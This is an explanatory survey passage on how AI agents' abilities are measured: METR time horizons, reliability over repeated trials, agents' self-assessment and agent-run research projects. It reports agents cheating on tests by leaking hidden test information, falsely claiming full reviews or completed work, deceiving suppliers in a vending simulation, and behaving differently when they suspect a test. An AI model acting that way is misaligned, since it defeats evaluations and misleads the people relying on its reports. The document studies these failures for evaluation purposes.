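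The person in the comparison is also new to the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Suppose a bank's software fails, and an outside programmer spends a day finding the fault, most of it learning how the system works. The bank's own engineer might find it in an hour, so an agent that can do the outsider's day of work would save the bank only an hour of its engineer's time.

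METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and time horizons vary widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. For GPQA, competition mathematics and programming, horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, though they grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

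A model's time horizon can differ greatly between kinds of task. METR's note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two hours for software tasks but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These estimates are from 2025, and the levels have surely risen since, but METR still expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The method may not apply to some kinds of work, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. OpenAI found no such pattern on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but it did not predict whether a model would succeed, and METR's author doesn't know why.

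Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the "messier" tasks in their suite, which had more of the complications of real work. METR later found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Code can pass every test and still be badly documented or too awkwardly written for a colleague to accept.

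The length of task an agent can complete also depends on how precisely the task is specified. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Such projects would take a person weeks or months, so the agents had in effect exceeded a horizon of 100 hours in early 2026, when the best horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours. The requirements for a compiler are unusually exact, and an agent can test its work against them thousands of times.

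Three years of full-time work on a doctorate is about 6,000 hours, or roughly seven doublings from a working week. If the length of tasks that agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would go from week-long tasks to doctorate-length ones in a little over two years.

The METR author warns against this kind of extrapolation. All the tasks in METR's earlier suites are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months involve other people. The author says nobody can tell whether an agent with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project entirely alone or would need normal feedback from a manager, because the suites had no tasks in which an agent and a person exchange work repeatedly. This difference matters for a doctorate because a candidate has a supervisor throughout but must do the project independently.

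Cotra raises a different problem, which is that very long tasks may not really exist. A project that takes one programmer a month is much easier to divide among several people than debugging one failing test, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller ones. If that holds generally, agents that can handle 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. Cotra expects this to work surprisingly well for many software projects but doubts that it will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

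Cotra's possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before solving it. Much doctoral research is similar, in that a student often can't divide the work in advance because the result of one experiment determines the next.

### Cheating on test tasks

When scoring is automatic, an agent can succeed without doing the task. METR defines *cheating* as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide the final scores.

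In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that the prompts in a harness can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the summary before publication, which is a reason for some caution, although the text is unflattering to the company.

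METR concluded that Sol's horizon depended heavily on how it detected cheating and how it scored the runs with cheating. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs on 16-hour tasks, 40% without cheating and 30% by cheating. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%, and the formula with a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 10 hours. If METR throws out the runs with cheating, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the horizon is 22 hours. If METR accepts every pass, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 43 hours.

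The spread was apparently far larger for Sol. 新智元's *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, gives estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours, and an uncertainty range of 5 to 11,400 hours. The two estimates presumably come from counting the cheating as failure and as success, respectively. Neither is very useful as a measure of ability.

Counting cheating as failure gives a fair picture of what the agent delivers, because a client who asked for working software and got a trick that fools the tests would say the job had failed. But it may underestimate what the agent could do, since a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if no shortcut had been available. Throwing out the runs with cheating avoids this problem, but agents probably cheat most on tasks they find hard, so the remaining runs would overrepresent easy tasks. Accepting passes that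 METR knows involved cheating seems indefensible, but METR still accepts those where it doesn't detect the cheating.

### Objections to the tasks and the human times

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's graph is badly misleading about real work. Naam says that tests a machine can score favour cut-and-dried tasks over messy ones, even in computer science. Naam also compares the graph's horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's work with agents. At 80% success, the horizons expected from the graph are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

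Those ratios overstate the disagreement with METR's measurements. Naam estimated the models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, instead of using measured horizons. The staff's tasks also differ from METR's in more than messiness, because they come from people who know their projects well. Given METR's own warnings, a large gap is still to be expected. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the problem and has been working on it.

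METR's author strengthens the objection. AI companies train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training favours whatever behaviour succeeds. This works best when a program can check the answer. Companies could therefore train on any task that METR can score automatically, and they already train on many similar ones. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to write tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on, which the author says is hard.

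Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise reports faster progress mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies have deliberately pushed for improvement. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

The choice of tasks may also bias benchmarks. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but the author concedes that this selection could still favour one or the other.

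The human times are also open to dispute. Of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five, and the times for the rest were estimates. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. If three people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the task looks shorter than it is. In a pseudonymous analysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

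METR's author had already defended leaving out the failures, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. More importantly, the author argues that none of this affects the trend much. METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three in the human times barely changes the slope. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

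Two doubts about the trend remain. Tom Cunningham, also of METR, has pointed out that the human times for most of the long tasks are estimates, so a consistent error in them would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked for the data to check. If so, the hardest tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models' horizons would be too low.

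Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, disputes the statistical assumption that every doubling of the time horizon is an equal step. After reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve, Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

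From GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the best models advanced through task lengths where gains were easier, so some of that growth probably took less real improvement than the graph suggests. The later growth, from tasks of one hour to tasks of a working week, was at least as fast without that advantage.

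## Repeated trials and reliability over long tasks

A time horizon usually assumes a 50% success rate, and few people would delegate work at that rate. Suppose a manager gives an agent 20 tasks that would each take a person a week, and it succeeds at 10. If an automatic test can identify the good results in minutes, the agent has saved ten weeks of work. If the manager has to check every result in detail, that may take up much of the time saved, and the harm from one missed failure could outweigh the value of the successes.

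Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant but not in a system that acts on its own. They point out that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers review the output before it takes effect. When a customer-service agent issues refunds on its own, nobody checks them before they are paid.

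### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task in two ways. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If attempts are independent, an agent with a 50% success rate has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 0.4% chance of succeeding all eight times (pass^8). With a 90% success rate, the chance of eight successes is 43%. To reach 90% on pass^8, an agent needs a success rate of 98.7% on each attempt.

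Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, suits tasks such as proof search, where a checker can discard the failures. Pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. An airline needs its agent to apply the cancellation rules correctly for every customer, so one success in eight attempts is not enough.

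Real agents do better on pass^k than the formula suggests, because their failures cluster on particular tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of 63 runs (92%) and passed 20 tasks at least once (95%). Three of its five failures were on the one task it never passed. The other two were on one or two tasks, so it passed 18 or 19 tasks all three times (86% or 90%). If each attempt had an independent 92% chance of success, it would be expected to pass 78% of tasks all three times.

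### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, however far it has already got. Success then declines like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

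S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here *S* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's human time and *T* is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the model's good fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any subtask means failing the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

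If *T* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *q* is *T* × ln(q)/ln(0.5). This is 0.32*T* at 80%, 0.15*T* at 90% and 0.0145*T* at 99%. For GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about 40 hours, the corresponding horizons are 13 hours, 6 hours and 35 minutes. Cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten, such as from 1% to 0.1%, divides the horizon by about ten. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. Ord put this lag at about four years when horizons doubled every seven months. At the more recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the lag is a little under two years.

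METR's measurements fit this model only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, rather than the predicted 19. Ord considered that difference within the margin of error, but most later AI models also have shorter 80% horizons than predicted. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted slopes to METR's newer suite. For 19 of 20 models, those slopes imply an 80% horizon of a quarter or less of the 50% horizon.

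Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^c)

When *c* is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When *c* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Agents therefore do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

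The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% point but a great deal at high reliability. The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *c* = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
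| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 3 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |

In Hamilton's fits to the real data, the gap was even wider: the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve was only a twentieth as long as on METR's. METR's curve fits slightly better, but not by enough to show which curve is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The original estimate of 35 minutes is probably too long.

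METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. A tester would also need to see an agent succeed on about 300 tasks in a row to be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. Faulty tasks also distort the results far more at this level. If bugs make 2% of the tasks impossible, a perfect agent scores 98%, and the test shows no 99% horizon of any length. METR still expects the true high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar pace to the ones it measures.

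### Tasks that fail every time

The apparent fall in the failure rate may have another cause, which Ord had already mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and averaging over them can produce a falling rate even if the rate is constant within each task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 47% on ten-hour tasks and 44% on 20-hour tasks. The constant-rate model, starting from 47%, would predict 22% for the 20-hour tasks. The average falls so little because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at ten hours, so the extra length reduces success almost only on the easy ones. The agent has not become more careful after the tenth hour. Zhao proves that the success curve alone is not enough to distinguish this mix of tasks from a failure rate that falls during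 a task.

Repeated runs of the same task show that failures are far from independent. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, its overall success rate would be 50%, but it would succeed on four attempts out of four on 35% of the tasks. If it instead had a 50% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would do so on 6%. An analysis that Zhao cites found that, across all of METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs on a task were all successes or all failures. If runs were independent, about 60% would be.

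Agents are more dependable over repeated trials than the constant-rate model with independent runs predicts. Under that model, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four is a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, so an ordinary horizon of 40 hours would correspond to about 17 hours instead of 10. An employer with recurring work can also learn which tasks an agent handles and give it only those, but this helps much less with a research project, where most tasks come up once.

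Researchers do not yet know whether the failure rate rises or falls within a task. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate the two explanations and found no evidence of a falling rate. For nine of the ten leading models on the newer suite, the main analysis suggested that the rate rises, as it would if errors compound. When Zhao included only tasks on which METR had timed people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten. Zhao also assumed that the beginning of a long task is as easy as a short task, but Zhao's own experiments cast doubt on that.

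### Checking, retrying and dividing the work

In the constant-rate model, one failed subtask ruins the whole task, but an agent that notices its mistakes can correct them and still finish. If a task has 100 steps and a 1% chance of error at each, the chance of completing it without checks is 0.99^100, or 37%. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and the agent gets one more try at the step, again with a 1% chance of error. The chance of an uncorrected error falls to about 0.11% per step, and the chance of completing the task rises to 90%, even though the agent's error rate on each attempt is still 1%.

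Retrying works only if errors are partly random. With four attempts per task and a perfect check on the results, an agent with a 50% success rate on every task would complete 94% of them. An agent with GPT-5's pattern would complete only about 65%, because it fails a third of the tasks on every attempt.

Zhao's experiments suggest why dividing a task can help. Two small open models worked through chains of steps that a program could check one at a time. In one experiment, one of the models got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. The same steps were harder in the longer task, mostly because the model had to look things up in longer lists of data. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the error rate fell to that of a short task. These were artificial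 exercises without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents.

Someone or something also has to check that the intermediate result is correct. In software, a test can often do this. In much other work, only the agent itself or another agent is available to do it, so the check depends on how well agents judge their own or each other's work.

### Consistency across two years of models

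Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files, and the 26 of tau-bench's 50 original airline tasks that were free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats and asked agents how confident they were.

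They measure consistency as the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do.

The team found that accuracy had risen rapidly over two years but reliability had improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the team merely reworded the request. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often, and their most common remaining violations were wrong charges or refunds.

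The consistency measure ignores accuracy by design, so an agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds every time scores as no more consistent. An agent that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time scores as less consistent, although it is more useful. Pass^5 could therefore have improved a lot while this measure improved little. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

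### Agents' estimates of their own success

An unreliable agent would be much easier to use if it could flag its own likely failures. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this ability on 100 difficult programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). One agent wrote a solution, and a second agent running the same model read it and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was far higher than the true success rate: 73% against 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

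The estimates also barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Reviewers who had seen the finished code did no better at this than agents who had seen only the task, and possibly slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassured the reviewers. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting and correctly named the main risk. The reviewer who saw the finished code estimated 82%, but the code failed.

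Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that got an estimate of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence fell as much for good solutions as for bad ones. The other two models' confidence fell more for bad solutions, though with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

Agreement among several models does not necessarily make their predictions reliable either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

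The reviewers could only read the code, and a reviewer that could run it would probably do better. The models are also about a year old. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, had improved noticeably in newer models. On GAIA, however, the newer models' confidence estimates were no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates do not help users decide which results to check.

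### Reports of work that agents did not do

Most people judge an agent's work by its final report, so an inaccurate report can hide a failure. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files, for example to audit a billing service for security problems or check a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted into the models' working memory, and the instructions asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. The researchers then compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened.

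In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though the team counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Of these incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading because the agent either claimed a full review (53%) or didn't mention the gap (27%). The table shows four of the 12 models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review falsely |
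| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

The team had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. This suggests that the agents weren't just skipping files that don't matter, as an experienced reviewer might reasonably do. In a separate experiment, the team required agents to hand parts of the review to other agents. The agents opened more of the files, but a large majority of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on claims from such helper agents without verifying them.

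Similar problems appear in programming. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other agents, compared final reports with the record of what happened. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. This small sample suggests that an agent's claims of success need checking more than its admissions of failure.

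*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) likewise found that 69% of the false claims in its collection overstated the success of the task. Many of these claims had some basis in fact. One agent had to make sure that database tables kept the same indexes, which speed up searches, when the software created, rebuilt or recovered the tables. Two tests passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But its code stopped before reaching the indexes for tables with a certain kind of key, a case the tests did not cover.

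Agents' reports leave out a great deal, even when the work succeeds. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared answers to the same questions about the state of a task, based on either the full record or only the agent's reports. Accuracy was 40.7 percentage points lower with only the reports. The gap was 34.8 points for 30 repairs that had passed hidden tests. Agents could often answer when asked directly, but a supervisor who hasn't heard about a workaround has no reason to ask about it.

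*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the study here closest to doctoral work. It tested nine models on the same 178 real requests, which users had sent to a scientific agent called K-Dense Web along with attached files. A typical request might include data on gene activity and ask which genes differ between two conditions. Three language models scored the written answers and any files the agents produced. A score of 8 out of 10 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

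GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 8.04 (interval 7.80 to 8.23), but two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5. Every model scored lower on scientific accuracy (6.22 on average) than on communication (7.33). The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges found in 31% of their assessments. The agent left no file in 48% of runs, though some requests may not have needed one.

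K-Bench has no human baseline, and no scientist graded the work, so the scores can't show how close these agents are to a person with a doctorate. The judges agreed fairly well on the models' ranking but not on their absolute scores. K-Dense, whose staff wrote the paper, offers its own harness for such work and tested the models without it, so it has some interest in low scores. The gap between accuracy and communication is harder to dismiss because it appears in all nine models.

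### A simulated year in business

In most of these tests, a mistake counts as a failure. In a business, a mistake costs some money, and the outcome depends on whether the agent recovers. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 to run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent manages stock, prices and negotiations while some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. A slide from the AI Engineer conference (2026) lists 2,000 turns for a run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

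In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench leaderboard with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Each figure is an average of about six runs, and the leaderboard's margins of error are $1,000 or more, so small differences mean little. All these agents ran a business for a simulated year and made a profit, but Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's result.

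The bank balance also doesn't show how an agent made its money, so a profitable agent may still be unreliable. Andon Labs found that all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

Claude Fable 5.2 placed 12th in November in a test of running a vending machine for a year, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its low score may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test, so it might perform differently in a real shop.

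Andon Labs has since created *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 lost money. Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, but it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. One of the other models' businesses, which sold funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. No human founders took part for comparison, and most would also be losing money after three days.

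## Research projects carried out by agents

Some research projects have a fairly clear measure of success. If the goal is to train a language model faster, an agent can try hundreds of changes, time the training, and keep the changes that help. Other projects start from a question, such as what gives a language model its personality, and the researchers have to decide what would count as an answer. Doctoral research is usually closer to this second kind.

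Most of the evidence comes from research on AI itself. Agents can run these experiments entirely on a computer, and AI companies badly want to know whether agents can speed up AI development.

### Research with a fixed score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

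This is strong evidence of research ability, since the agents were compared with specialists in the same field. But people had already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them, so an agent could tell after each experiment whether it had made progress. Comparing best methods also favours whoever can test the most ideas, and agents can test a great many.

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models on a version focused on optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Each model's score is how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record its best run closed. Claude Fable 5 came first with 81.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 53.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35.9%, and the older GPT-5.5 reached 8.1%.

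Fable 5 worked for almost nine days, and about half its progress came after the first 24 hours. An agent with a score to guide it can evidently keep improving its work for more than a week. No model matched the human record, but that record is the best result of an open competition, so most researchers wouldn't match it either.

METR tests agents on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of a strong result on this test and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication.

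Agents did much worse in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test Epoch AI published in October 2026. The task was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

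A fixed score is therefore not enough to make research easy for agents. In the speedrun, an agent can get a long way by combining and adjusting known techniques, but Epoch AI's task required a new idea. It also compared agents with a human method that had worked, and most new ideas in machine learning don't. A good researcher with the same budget might well have found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That may have lowered its score, although the same model won Prime Intellect's comparison.

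### Shadow evaluations

In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent tries to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its answer. Kirgis and colleagues devised the method to test open-ended research. Because the findings are unpublished, the agent can't look them up or remember them. The authors have spent months on the question, so they can judge an answer in more depth than a reviewer who spends a few hours on it.

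The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference. The "Personas" paper examines whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on a behaviour it had not directly trained.

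The "TabPFN" paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm for this drop in accuracy without knowing the right answers for the new data. The alarm had to ignore harmless changes and exploit a feature of these models that other kinds lack.

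Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a harness that accepts models from different companies. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate credits for renting GPUs, the processors used to train models. It also had its own computer and full access to the web. It could hand work to *subagents*, which are copies of the model with a fresh context. It could get reviews from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that was given only the finished paper. The goal was a paper good enough for a top AI conference.

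The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. They stepped in three times during the runs, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
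| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and suspected that the agent had made many of its choices after seeing the results.

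Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They also found a few minor results interesting. Earlier work had shown that training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. The TabPFN agent's alarm beat two established ones on artificial data, but its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on real data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

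The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the 11 team collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The same group's median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%.

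Kirgis and colleagues also found no cheating. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent had been told to double-check their work and caught every case. Both agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. This record is better than the one Smyth and colleagues reported, which included false claims of complete file reviews. It suggests that explicit instructions to check can help a good deal.

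### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures. The most basic was poor judgment about how much evidence a publishable paper needs. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours, when a quick test of its first idea gave some positive results. Both agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, and they rejected promising hypotheses after tests too weak to be conclusive. Because they tested their most ambitious ideas first, they were left with their least interesting ones.

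The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity, mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded poorly partly because the reviews listed fatal problems next to trivial ones, and they gave both similar weight. When one outside tool was far more lenient than the others, both agents cited its assessment in their final reports.

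Neither agent recognised a dead end and restarted its project as a whole, although a researcher can do this without having a new idea. The TabPFN agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent more than a hundred hours on a paper arguing that what it had tried to build was impossible. It could have given the question to a subagent without describing the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used subagents this way.

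The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check their balance at any time and were encouraged to spend the credits. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at estimating what they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

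The agents gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers ran to ten pages when the limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The agents acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Each agent had one paid credit for the best AI reviewing tool, and one agent never used its credit.

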